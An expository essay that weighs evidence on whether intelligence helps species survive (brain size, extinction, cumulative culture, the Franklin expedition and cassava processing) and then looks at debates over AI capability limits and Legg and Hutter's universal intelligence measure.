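In 2007, Daniel Sol and colleagues compared death rates in 236 species of birds. Adults of species with larger brains for their size were less likely to die in a given year. This fits the "cognitive buffer" hypothesis that large brains help animals cope with new problems. *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* reports that parrots with relatively large brains also live longer. But longer life may also favor larger brains, because an animal that lives longer has more time to use what it learns.

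Comparing individuals reduces this problem. Møller and Erritzøe (2017), in *Brain size in birds is related to traffic accidents*, examined 3,521 birds of 251 species that people had brought to a taxidermist. Birds that had died in traffic had relatively smaller brains than the rest, but their hearts, livers and lungs showed no such difference. However, the study compared them only with other dead birds, so it doesn't show that birds with larger brains lived longer overall.

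The advantage of a large brain also depends on the risk of predation. *Predation risk in relation to brain size in alternative prey*, a Finnish study of 486 small birds, found that those that escaped pygmy owls had larger skulls than those that didn't, but only when the risk of attack was high. In *Annual variation in predation risk is related to the direction of selection*, Jaatinen, Møller and Öst (2019) found that female eider ducks with relatively large heads survived better in dangerous years and worse in safe ones, and suggested that large-brained birds make slower but more accurate decisions.

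Brain size is an indirect measure of intelligence, so testing wild animals' abilities directly is useful. In *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023) tested 143 wild mice in a South African semi-desert and recorded which ones survived the dry season. The tests measured attention and how well the mice opened lids for food, escaped from a box, learned which door was open, relearned when the open door changed, and went around a transparent barrier.

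Scores on different tasks did not correlate significantly. The first principal component explained 20.4% of the variance, but even six unrelated scores would give at least 17%. Mice with higher scores on this component did not live longer, though mice that quickly mastered the escape box or the barrier did, as did males that relearned the doors well. Those that opened more lids died sooner, possibly because bold animals take more risks for food.

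These results count against a general factor that helps striped mice survive, but the evidence that specific skills help is also weak. Rochais and colleagues tested 24 possible relationships between task scores and survival, including whether the effects varied with sex, age and weight. They found four with P values between 0.033 and 0.045, when chance alone would produce about one below 0.05. The barrier result came from only 31 mice.

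*The quick are the dead* reports the opposite result for relearning in pheasants. Birds that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer after release into the wild. If a habit usually works, keeping it may be safer than changing it readily. Together, these studies suggest that selection often favours particular abilities in particular conditions, with no general pressure to become smarter.

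### Large brains and extinction

Large brains may also help individuals but endanger their species. In 2016, Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues studied 474 mammal species and found that larger brains for a given body size indirectly increased the risk of extinction. Large-brained species have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters, so their populations recover slowly from losses.

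Suppose that each female in two species leaves two daughters that survive to breed, after two years in one species and after ten in the other. The first population will grow by about 41% a year and the second by about 7%. If hunters kill a tenth of each population every year, the first will still grow by 27% a year, but the second will shrink by 3.5% a year and halve in about 20 years.

Jacob Dembitzer and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in 2022. They compared 50 mammal species that went extinct during the Late Quaternary, when people were spreading around the world, with 291 that survived. The survivors had brains about 53% larger on average than extinct relatives of similar body size. Larger brains may have helped them change their behaviour when human hunters arrived or the climate changed.

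Both findings could be right, because one concerns the disadvantage of slow reproduction and the other the overall outcome. Gonzalez-Voyer's team also studied whether living species are under threat, which is partly a forecast, while Dembitzer's team studied extinctions that had already happened. If small-brained species were more likely to die out earlier, the mammals alive today are a biased sample. People contributed heavily to the threats in both studies, so neither shows how large brains affect extinction without people.

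*Slowly but Surely* adds evidence from primates. Species with larger brains start breeding later, so their young must survive longer before they can reproduce. But the young survive better, and brain size affects their survival about twice as strongly as body size does. Large-brained primates also have more stable populations, but they cannot multiply quickly, so a sudden drop in numbers can be more dangerous for them than for a fast-breeding species.

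### Horseshoe crabs and the meaning of success

Klotz uses the evidence on mammals in his larger case against the survival value of general intelligence. He points out that horseshoe crabs have existed, with little change in shape, for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Crocodilians have lasted for about 250 million years and sharks for over 400 million.

These examples show that animals can last without general intelligence. They are much weaker evidence against the value of intelligence, because they compare whole groups with one species. The four horseshoe crab species alive today did not exist 450 million years ago. Dornhaus gives the average lifespan of a mammal species as about 1 to 10 million years, which is a fairer comparison. If whole lineages count, ours is as old as the horseshoe crab's, because our ancestors were also alive 450 million years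 ago. Horseshoe crabs' bodies have changed less since then.

Survivorship bias is also a problem, because counting only the lineages that lasted makes their way of life look safe. Trilobites had no general intelligence either, and they died out about 252 million years ago. Klotz accepts this but replies that some unintelligent lineages have lasted for an extraordinarily long time and no generally intelligent one has. That is true, but no generally intelligent lineage arose early enough to have lasted that long.

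Klotz is right that our species' 300,000 years are too few to tell whether it is a long-lived one. If species died out at a constant rate and lasted 1 million years on average, 74% would reach 300,000 years. If they averaged 10 million years, 97% would. Our survival so far is therefore almost as likely for a short-lived kind of species as for a long-lived one. The extinction of the Neanderthals about 40,000 years ago supports Klotz's argument, since their brains were as large as ours, although competition with our own species may have contributed.

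His other measure of success is biomass. In 2018, Bar-On and colleagues estimated how much carbon different forms of life contain.

| Group | Carbon (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Plants | 450 |
| Bacteria | 70 |
| Fungi | 12 |
| Archaea (single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria) | 7 |
| Protists (such as amoebas and many algae) | 4 |
| All animals | 2 |
| Livestock | 0.1 |
| Humans | 0.06 |
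| Wild mammals | 0.007 |

Humans make up only about 0.01% of the world's biomass, so Klotz ranks general intelligence near the bottom by that measure of success. But this again compares one species with groups of many species. The roughly 400,000 plant species contain an average of about 1 million tonnes of carbon each, and humans contain about 50 times as much. Humans also outweigh all wild mammals combined by more than eight to one.

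This doesn't prove that intelligence is the best route to high biomass, because Antarctic krill contain about 0.05 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly as much as humans. Insects would rank first by number of species, and humans would rank last because they are the only surviving species of their genus. Whether intelligence looks successful therefore depends on the measure. Klotz suspects people of choosing measures that favour humans, but comparing a single species with a whole kingdom puts humans at a disadvantage.

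### Mass extinctions and asteroids

Klotz treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. An asteroid impact 66 million years ago led to the loss of about 76% of species, including all the dinosaurs except birds. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to live in burrows or water. Mammals evolved larger brains mainly afterwards, when they moved into roles the dinosaurs had left empty. He finds a similar pattern in the extinction 252 million years ago, which killed about 81% of marine species.

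No generally intelligent species was alive at either time, so these events cannot show how one would fare. At most, they can show whether somewhat cleverer animals survived more often. Klotz points out that researchers do not list intelligence among the traits that helped. But fossil brains are rare, and a study that did not measure brain size could not have detected its effect. In 2021, Christopher Torres and colleagues did suggest that the larger forebrains of modern birds' ancestors helped them survive the impact. They relied largely on one well-preserved skull of an extinct relative, so this is not much more than an interesting possibility.

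An intelligent species could also have prevented the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Klotz calls this kind of objection the most compelling one, but says that no intelligent species has demonstrated that it can prevent its own extinction. People have at least shown on a small scale that an asteroid can be deflected. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. Deflecting an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, which was about 10 kilometres across, would be far harder, but no other species can even detect an asteroid in advance.

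### Can only an intelligent species destroy itself?

Klotz's most serious argument is that general intelligence seems to be the only biological strategy that threatens the survival of the species using it. He points to dangers that people create for themselves, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

Taken literally, this is false. Dornhaus describes "evolutionary suicide", in which selection favours a trait that benefits individuals but drives the species to extinction. Sabre-toothed cats may be an example, because specialising in large prey helped each cat but left the species vulnerable when such prey became scarce. Klotz himself uses these cats to show how a short-term advantage can become fatal. Some bacteria also poison their own surroundings. In 2018, Christoph Ratzke and colleagues described a soil bacterium that made its laboratory medium so acidic that entire populations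 died within a day.

Organisms without brains or intelligence can also cause global disasters. Cyanobacteria released the oxygen that made animal life possible, but Dornhaus notes that this oxygen also caused a mass extinction of bacteria that could not tolerate it. The example only partly answers Klotz, because the cyanobacteria survived.

A narrower version of Klotz's claim is more plausible. The laboratory bacteria killed only themselves and not their relatives elsewhere, but humans may be the first species able to wipe itself out worldwide within a few years. If mammal species last about a million years on average, their natural risk of extinction is around 1 in 10,000 per century. A self-made risk of just 1 in 1,000 per century would be ten times as great. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would last about 100,000 more years on average, much less than a typical mammal species. The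 philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 6 over the next century. His figure is a personal judgement and includes disasters that leave survivors, but even a far lower one would support the narrower claim.

It is less clear whether intelligence will always carry this danger. Klotz argues that every major capability it brings carries a corresponding existential risk, which is hard to reconcile with anaesthetics and reading glasses. He also argues that intelligent species create such risks faster than they learn to control them, but humans are the only example, and they have had nuclear weapons for less than a century. Risks could fall as people learn to manage them, or rise as weapons become cheaper.

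This is also the part of his argument that matters most for artificial general intelligence. Klotz thinks that even a system with well-chosen goals would pose the same danger, because it could change the world in ways it could not predict. The human record of creating risks is relevant to that claim, while how long horseshoe crabs have survived has little to do with it.

### How likely was human-like intelligence?

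Critics also see the rarity of human-like intelligence as a sign that it has little evolutionary value. In 1995, the biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan debated whether it was worth searching for radio signals from other civilisations. Mayr estimated that as many as 50 billion species had lived on Earth, and only one had developed the intelligence needed for a civilisation. Eyes, by contrast, had evolved at least 40 times. Sagan replied that intelligence might evolve in many ways, each unlikely, but with a substantial combined probability. He also thought it was better to be smart than stupid, other things being equal.

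Mayr and Sagan can both be right about the odds, because a planet needs only one such species. If each of 50 billion species had an independent 1 in 50 billion chance, the probability of at least one success would be about 63%. This calculation treats species as separate attempts, although closely related species share most of their history. In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, Miles uses a similar count of species to argue that human intelligence is a one-in-a-billion event. He adds that it can never evolve further because culture has replaced natural selection. But culture does not stop selection, which continues as long as heritable differences affect how many children people have.

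Dornhaus explains the rarity by sexual selection. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller developed this hypothesis, which holds that large human brains evolved because they impressed potential mates, much as a peacock's tail does. That could explain why human brains grew so fast and why other primates on the savannah did not evolve large ones. She also notes that early humans did not become more numerous as their brains expanded. But *Homo erectus*, which had a larger brain than earlier human relatives, did spread to much of Asia.

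Some experiments show that competition for mates can affect learning. The New York Times (2014) describes a study in which Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki made fruit flies monogamous, so males no longer competed for females. After a few dozen generations, the males were worse at learning. In guppies, brain size and male sexual traits share some of their genetic basis, according to *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*.

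This makes the hypothesis possible, but human brains are unlike most sexual ornaments. A peacock grows his long tail when he is old enough to mate, and peahens never grow one. Human brains are large in both sexes and grow mostly in early childhood. Mate choice by both sexes could explain why both have large brains, but it does not easily explain the early growth. The hypothesis also does not easily meet Dornhaus's own standard that a scientific explanation of human intelligence must predict how intelligent other species will be. Sexual selection predicts that some species will have extravagant traits, but not which ones will have extravagant brains. Explanations based on cooperation and culture face a similar problem, since they must account for why only humans developed cooperation and culture to such a degree.

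### Why our own existence is poor evidence

We can't estimate how likely human intelligence was to evolve just from the fact that it did. Suppose it evolves on one in ten planets with life in one possible universe and on one in a billion in another, and both have enough planets for it to happen somewhere. In both universes, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it happened. The observation has a probability of 1 in each, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't favour either. Some philosophers disagree because they think a person is more likely to exist in a universe with more observers. They would count our existence as evidence for the first universe, but this depends on a disputed principle about probability, not on the fossil record.

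Evidence from timing has the same problem. Dornhaus calculates that Earth lacked human-like intelligence for about 99.9987% of its history and infers that such intelligence is improbable. But people started asking about their origins soon after they became able to, so intelligence was bound to look recent. The time intelligence took to evolve is more informative than the percentage. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, it would probably have appeared much earlier in the Earth's habitable period.

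Later versions of his argument suppose that evolution must pass through n very unlikely steps within a habitable period of length T. On the planets where it succeeds, the average time left after the last step is:

T / (n + 1)

If Earth will be habitable for 5.5 billion years in total and has about 1 billion left, that timing suggests four or five such steps. This rough guess is based on a single planet and assumes the steps were hard, not merely slow.

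Better evidence comes from animals whose intelligence was not necessary for us to exist, such as octopuses and crows, as the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012. The last common ancestor of humans and crows lived over 300 million years ago, and that of humans and octopuses well over 500 million years ago. Humans would still exist if crows had never made tools and octopuses had never learned to open jars. Since complex problem-solving evolved separately in these lineages, it probably isn't a rare accident, which supports Dornhaus's view that aliens may well be smart. However, humans are the only species known to have built radio telescopes.

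## How much of human success comes from individual intelligence

No human could build a radio telescope alone from raw materials. The people who built the first ones had learned metalworking, mathematics and the theory of radio waves from others. Anthropologists use the term cumulative culture for knowledge and technology that people improve over generations until they go beyond what one person could invent. If cumulative culture explains most human achievement, people may give too much credit to individual intelligence.

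Other animals also learn from each other. In 2024, two teams reported that bumblebees and chimpanzees could learn from companions how to solve puzzles that no untrained animal had solved alone. But researchers had taught those companions the solutions, and nothing that wild animals pass on comes close to the technology of even a small human society.

### Franklin's crew and the Polar Inuit

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that people are not nearly clever enough to work out for themselves how to survive in any one habitat. They ask readers to imagine landing in November on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where winter temperatures average between −25 °C and −35 °C. The Inuit of this region made parkas from caribou killed in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness. They sewed waterproof boots with bone needles that made holes narrower than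 the thread. They had no firewood, so they burned seal fat in stone lamps. They strengthened short driftwood bows with a web of sinew.

In 1846, ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships near King William Island. Boyd writes in *Culture* that all 129 of his men died, mainly from starvation and scurvy, in a region where Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903 and learned from the local Netsilik Inuit how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. His crew survived and completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

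Boyd and colleagues conclude that Franklin's men had the same intelligence as the Inuit, and two years to use it, but lacked the Inuit's knowledge. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Inuit lived in small groups and Amundsen's crew had only seven men. Even skilled hunters might have struggled to feed Franklin's 129 men in one place.

A better example comes from northwest Greenland, where an epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed many of the older Polar Inuit. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks, bows or fishing spears. They remembered these tools and had every reason to want them, but were unable to recreate them for about 40 years. When Inuit from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools around 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once and their population grew.

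Both cases compare people who had certain knowledge with people of roughly equal intelligence who didn't, so they show how much knowledge matters but not how much intelligence does. To show that, one would need a less intelligent animal with access to the same knowledge. In the late 1940s, two psychologists raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home and tried hard to teach her to speak, but she learned only about four words.

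There may be no answer to what share of human success comes from intelligence. If a field is 50 metres long and 20 metres wide, it makes no sense to ask how much of its area comes from its length, but one can ask how much larger the field would be if it were longer. Similarly, one can ask how much people need to understand a technology to improve it, and what they could do with more intelligence.

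### How people made cassava safe to eat

Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) describes a technique that people used for centuries without knowing why it worked. Bitter cassava (manioc) is a starchy root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the root, then wash it to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them.

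*The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* points out that cassava can do serious harm over the long term even when it contains too little cyanide to taste. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents sudden illness, so a sensible cook might skip the other steps in the Amazonian method. The damage can take years to appear, and by then nobody would connect it with a change in the recipe. Portuguese traders brought cassava to Africa without the Amazonian methods, and cyanide poisoning is still a problem in parts of the continent.

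Boyd and colleagues give a similar example from Fiji, where taboos stop pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating fish species that are often toxic. Women in the same community all know the taboos but give quite different reasons for them. They learn the taboos from women they respect, and the reasons seem to matter little.

These customs work well as long as conditions stay the same. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who don't know why a method works often can't adapt it when their materials or surroundings change. Cassava supports this point. During droughts and wars, hungry families in Africa have shortened the preparation, and outbreaks of konzo, a permanent paralysis of the legs, have followed. The chemist Howard Bradbury knew that an enzyme in cassava flour releases the cyanide as a gas when the flour is wet, so he suggested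 wetting the flour and spreading it in a thin layer for a few hours. Researchers who taught this method to women in a Congolese village reported no new cases of konzo during the trial.

### Pinker's cognitive niche

In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) gives reasoning a larger role. Plants and animals evolve defences such as poison and speed, and the animals that eat them usually have to evolve ways around these defences. People can invent a trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime, much faster than the plants and animals they eat can evolve a response.

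Pinker gives the example of how the Yanomamö people of the Amazon hunt armadillos. They recognise an occupied burrow by a kind of insect found only near its entrance, and blow in smoke from old termite nests, which burn slowly. Smoke rising elsewhere shows them the other exits, which they block. On one hunt, the men dug several holes without finding the animal. One of them then tied a knot in a long vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. The others put their ears to the ground to listen for the knot, and found the armadillo on the next attempt.

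The hunters may have inherited the smoking method, but Pinker thinks they improvised part of the solution. They also needed to talk and work together. In his view, reasoning, language and cooperation evolved together because each made the others more useful. A hunter who explains a trick to a friend can still use it himself, so he does the friend a large favour while giving up little. People therefore have a reason to cooperate, which in turn gives them a reason to talk.

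Pinker accepts that people learn most of what they know from others, and Boyd and colleagues accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and reasoning about causes. They disagree about whether people usually understand why their technology works. Pinker thinks somebody figured it out and told the others. Boyd and colleagues think useful changes often accumulate without anyone understanding them, much as mutations do.

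Pinker proposes looking for signs of natural selection on genes that affect intelligence, language or social behaviour. Finding them would not settle the disagreement, because a species that depended on culture would also evolve a brain suited to learning it. One of his examples is FOXP2, a gene that affects speech, but a 2018 study of people from many populations found no evidence of recent selection on it.

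There are other candidate explanations besides these two. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) lists the cultural hypothesis alongside others that emphasise long-distance running, shrinking prey or social manipulation.

### Comparing young children with apes

If humans succeed because they learn from each other, young children might be better than apes at social tasks before they are better at anything else. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this with 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orang-utans. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

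| Group | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orang-utans | 59% | 33% |

Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence. However, *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* notes that the chimpanzees were about ten years old on average. The children still had most of their development ahead of them, so human adults may still reason about objects better than chimpanzees do. The social tasks also involved a human partner, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage.

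Later results raise doubts about the physical tasks. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well on the battery as the apes. Ravens also did about as well as apes on a version of the tests. Either all these animals have similar abilities or the tests are not sensitive enough to tell them apart. If the tests are too insensitive, equal scores for children and chimpanzees are weak evidence of equal ability.

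Social learning may also have made individuals more intelligent. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orang-utans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In zoos, where both lived in similar conditions, the Sumatran orang-utans solved problems better. This fits the idea that a species with more chances to learn from others evolves better learning in general, though two species can differ for many other reasons.

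### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues, including Boyd, tested whether people could improve a device without understanding it better. The device was a four-spoked wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Each spoke had a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which made 20,736 possible wheels. A wheel speeds up more easily if the weights are close to the axle, but it starts faster if the top and right-hand weights are further out than the others, so the best design is a compromise.

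French students worked in chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and the next student then saw the last two designs and their speeds. Afterwards, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Random guessing would get about 3.3 right.

In the 14 chains that passed on only designs, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first person to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains closed around 70% of the gap. The average test score was 4.6 for the first person and 4.5 for the fifth, so people had built better wheels without understanding them better.

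In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory for the next student, and these chains improved about as quickly. Only 6 of the 56 inherited theories mentioned both principles. Students who inherited a theory about one principle understood that principle better and the other worse, apparently because they tried a narrower range of designs.

But the students started with some knowledge. Even the first ones did better than chance on the test, and they tended to try designs that would start quickly. Derex and colleagues acknowledge that this ability to focus on promising designs sped up the improvement. They did not test what one person could achieve in 25 attempts, so the experiment does not show that five people learning from each other do better than one person with the same number of tries. Zwirner and Thornton's *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (2015), an experiment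 on basket-making, found that people who worked alone also improved their designs from one attempt to the next.

François Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the wheel experiment in Lyon and reported in 2021 that understanding did increase as the wheels got faster. They argue that people improve tools by reasoning about how they work, and that other people's designs give them something to reason about. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* cites both results and describes the role of understanding as still debated. Osiurak's result does not refute Derex's, because understanding can grow during improvement without being necessary for it. The faster wheels may also have caused the better understanding, since students who inherit a fast wheel have seen a good design.

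Researchers can also ask people who make a traditional technology how well they understand it. Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood reported in 2021 that Hadza bow-makers in Tanzania understood some of the mechanical trade-offs in their bows but not others. One trade-off is that thicker limbs make a bow more powerful but also put it under more stress, so it is more likely to break. The finding doesn't fit the view that people copy blindly or the view that experts understand the whole design. It also doesn't show how much the people who first developed the bow understood.

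### What copying requires of a mind

A model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers shows that copying can leave everyone no better off, even though it seems like an easy way for a species to benefit from a few clever individuals. Suppose a hunting method yields 10 units of food if it suits current conditions and nothing otherwise. Conditions change in one generation out of ten, and the old method stops working. People who work out the right method for themselves always succeed, but learning uses up 2 units, so they gain 8.

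Copiers imitate a random member of the previous generation and spend nothing. If p is the share of copiers and u is the chance that conditions change, a copier's long-run chance of success is:

(1 − u)(1 − p) / (1 − (1 − u)p)

When copiers are rare, copying works about 90% of the time, so they gain 9 units and become more common. As they spread, more people copy from other copiers, whose methods may be out of date. Once about 56% of people copy, copying works only 80% of the time and gains 8 units, and the population's average gain is the same as it was before anyone copied.

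Now suppose that everyone copies first, checks whether the method works, and learns alone only if it fails. Everybody succeeds, and the effort of learning alone reduces their gain in only one generation out of ten, so the average gain is 9.8. Copying helps here because people can recognise when a method fails and then learn one that works. The example assumes that checking is easy, which is often true of a hunting method but not of a cassava recipe.

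Boyd and colleagues describe other ways copying can help. People can trust their own observations when these are clear and copy when they are not. They can copy a good design and make small changes, which are more likely to be improvements than large ones. They can also copy whoever is most successful, even if they don't know which of that person's habits matter. This method requires the least intelligence, but people still have to judge who is successful and reproduce what that person does.

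Human children copy very faithfully. When an adult includes pointless steps while opening a puzzle box, children usually copy them, whereas chimpanzees mostly leave them out. The chimpanzees do better with the box, but their approach would be dangerous with cassava. Faithful copying also helps false beliefs and harmful customs spread.

Improvement requires change as well as accurate copying. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* names faithful copying and innovation as the main mental requirements of cumulative culture, and in its building task, improvements did not build up from one child to the next. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, experiments have found that improvements accumulate more when people can teach or talk to each other, and in larger or partly connected groups.

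Inuit hunters in West Greenland combined reasoning, copying and luck when they adapted their kayaks for guns. Kayaks drifted off course while hunters aimed, so in 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer tried to steady his, first by trailing a line behind it and then by attaching a wooden plate like a ship's rudder. Neither worked well. Younger hunters copied the plate anyway, but they made it badly and hid it below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates turned out to keep the kayak straight, and hunters went on improving them for 50 years. Nobody had planned this solution, but Reimer had understood the problem, and the younger hunters recognised that their version worked.

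### Would more intelligence bring more power?

Similar disagreements arise over how much an AI system more intelligent than people could achieve. In criticizing "thinkism", Kelly argues that thinking cannot replace experiments, which take time. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, two for choosing and designing it and eight for testing it. If the thinking took no time, the drug would still take eight years, and development would be only 1.25 times as fast.

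However, better thinking can change which experiments people run. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better predictions raised the success rate from one in ten to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. Whether anyone could predict this well is uncertain, because many drugs fail for reasons nobody yet understands.

Computation has replaced a great deal of laboratory work on protein structures. By 2022, the AI system AlphaFold had predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, while scientists had determined about 200,000 by experiment in half a century. Not all the predictions are accurate. Kelly is right that AlphaFold needed data, since it learned from the experimental results, but those results contained far more useful information than people had been able to extract from them.

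The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that what matters is power, not intelligence, and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Human biology has changed little over thousands of years, while technology has made people far more powerful. They expect AI to increase people's power in the same way, and to spread through the economy over decades because organisations and laws change slowly.

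The distinction between intelligence and power is useful, since Franklin's men were intelligent but had little power over the Arctic. Dornhaus goes further and says that the human impact on the planet is not clearly related to cognition, since cyanobacteria changed the atmosphere without it. But cyanobacteria did this as a by-product of one chemical process over a very long time. People have caused many different kinds of change in a few centuries, often on purpose, which is harder to explain without cognition.

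The history of technology also can't show that more intelligence would add little power, because human intelligence stayed roughly constant over that history. Even a small effect on the rate of invention could matter a great deal over time. A technology that improves by 1% a year becomes about 7 times better in 200 years, compared with about 52 times better at 2% a year. But improvements tend to get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping computer chips improving at the same rate took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Doubling brainpower might therefore speed up progress by much less than a factor of two.

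The AI Futures Project disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow change, partly because professionals often start using AI before their institutions approve it. It adds that slow adoption elsewhere would do little to delay AI companies that use their own systems to do research. But this reply only addresses how quickly AI spreads and improves, and a company that designs a new drug with AI still has to test it on patients.

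Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, tried to list the limits in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks how much an extra unit of intelligence is worth when other things stay the same, as an economist might ask about an extra worker on a farm. He names five things that can hold intelligence back:

- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow
- a lack of data
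- systems too complex or chaotic to predict
- constraints from people, such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics

Amodei thinks intelligence can eventually get around some of these limits, for example by inventing faster experiments. He predicts that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He has a commercial interest in optimism about AI.

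His tenfold speed-up would be hard to achieve. If a tenth of the work could not go any faster, the rest would have to take no time at all. In the drug example, where testing takes eight of the ten years, AI would have to shorten the tests or help people run many more of them at once. Running more tests would also require more laboratories and patients. In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones similarly argued that a whole economy's growth may depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve.

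Amodei supports his prediction with the history of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists now use to edit genes. Biologists had known of its DNA sequences since the 1980s but took about 25 years to use it this way, which suggests to him that more talented researchers could have made such discoveries much sooner. This is plausible, but part of the delay was a lack of data. Biologists worked out in 2005 that the system stores pieces of viral DNA, after reading enough viral genomes to find matches.

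Some critics object to comparing AI with individual people. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger argue that human intelligence is collective, so a system that beats one person on a test has not surpassed it. This follows naturally from the cultural account, and it means that it would be fairer to compare an AI system with a research institute. They also say that AI systems process information in isolation, but this poorly describes systems in which many copies of a model divide up a task and exchange results.

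The cultural account may even give a reason to expect a lot from AI. Language models learn from text that contains much of what people have accumulated, so they start with knowledge that Franklin's men lacked. They miss some of it, because some skills are hard to put into words and, as Rodriguez Louro and Rodger point out, around 80% of online content is in just ten languages. But a developer can copy a trained model in minutes, whereas a person has to learn a skill from the beginning. Pinker cites data showing that men in hunter-gatherer societies do not produce as much food as they eat until they are 18, and do not reach their peak until 32. Copies of a model will tend to share the same mistakes, however, so a million of them may be worse at correcting each other than a million people with different experiences.

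## How AI research defines and measures general intelligence

Claims that machines are or could be more intelligent than people assume that both can be measured on one scale. The general factor g cannot provide that scale, because it summarises differences between members of a group, not the ability of a single agent. AI researchers have therefore tried to define general capability for a single agent. They must all decide which problems to include and how much weight to give each, and many of their disagreements come from those choices.

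### A score over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for a person, a fly or a chess program. They turned their verbal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent is π, and μ is an environment it might face. On each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and it earns a reward if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one head, which is correct half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

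V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments where this total never exceeds 1, so V is always between 0 and 1. Σ adds up the results for every such environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. K(μ) is an environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each additional bit halves it. The sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

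Suppose there were only two environments, one with a complexity of 5 bits and the other with 10. Their weights would be 1/32 and 1/1,024. Agent A scores 0.6 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other, while agent B scores 0.5 and 1.0. If we multiply everything by 1,024 to avoid tiny numbers, the totals are:

A: 32 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.1 = 19.3

B: 32 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.0 = 17.0

A ranks higher, although B has by far the better average. Now exchange the two complexities:

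A: 1 × 0.6 + 32 × 0.1 = 3.8

B: 1 × 0.5 + 32 × 1.0 = 32.5

B now ranks far above A, and neither agent has changed.

Such an exchange is possible because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure complexity on a reference machine, a simple computer that can run any program. A game about prime numbers takes fewer bits to describe on a machine with a built-in command for primes than on a machine without one. Switching machines can change a complexity by no more than the length of a program that translates between their languages. But even a limit of 5 bits would allow the exchange in the example, and real translation programs can be much longer.

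Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a different reference machine can change the ranking, but they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines how large the effect can be. In one possible environment, a particular first action brings the maximum reward forever and any other brings nothing. On some machines this environment has such a short description that it gets 99.9% of the total weight. An agent that happens to start with the right action then scores over 0.999, and all other agents score under 0.001, whatever else they can do.

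With a more elaborate version of this trick, Leike and Hutter proved that any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, comes close to the top score on some machine. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". They considered such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring the machine's language to be easy to translate into a standard language doesn't help, because someone would still have to choose the standard.

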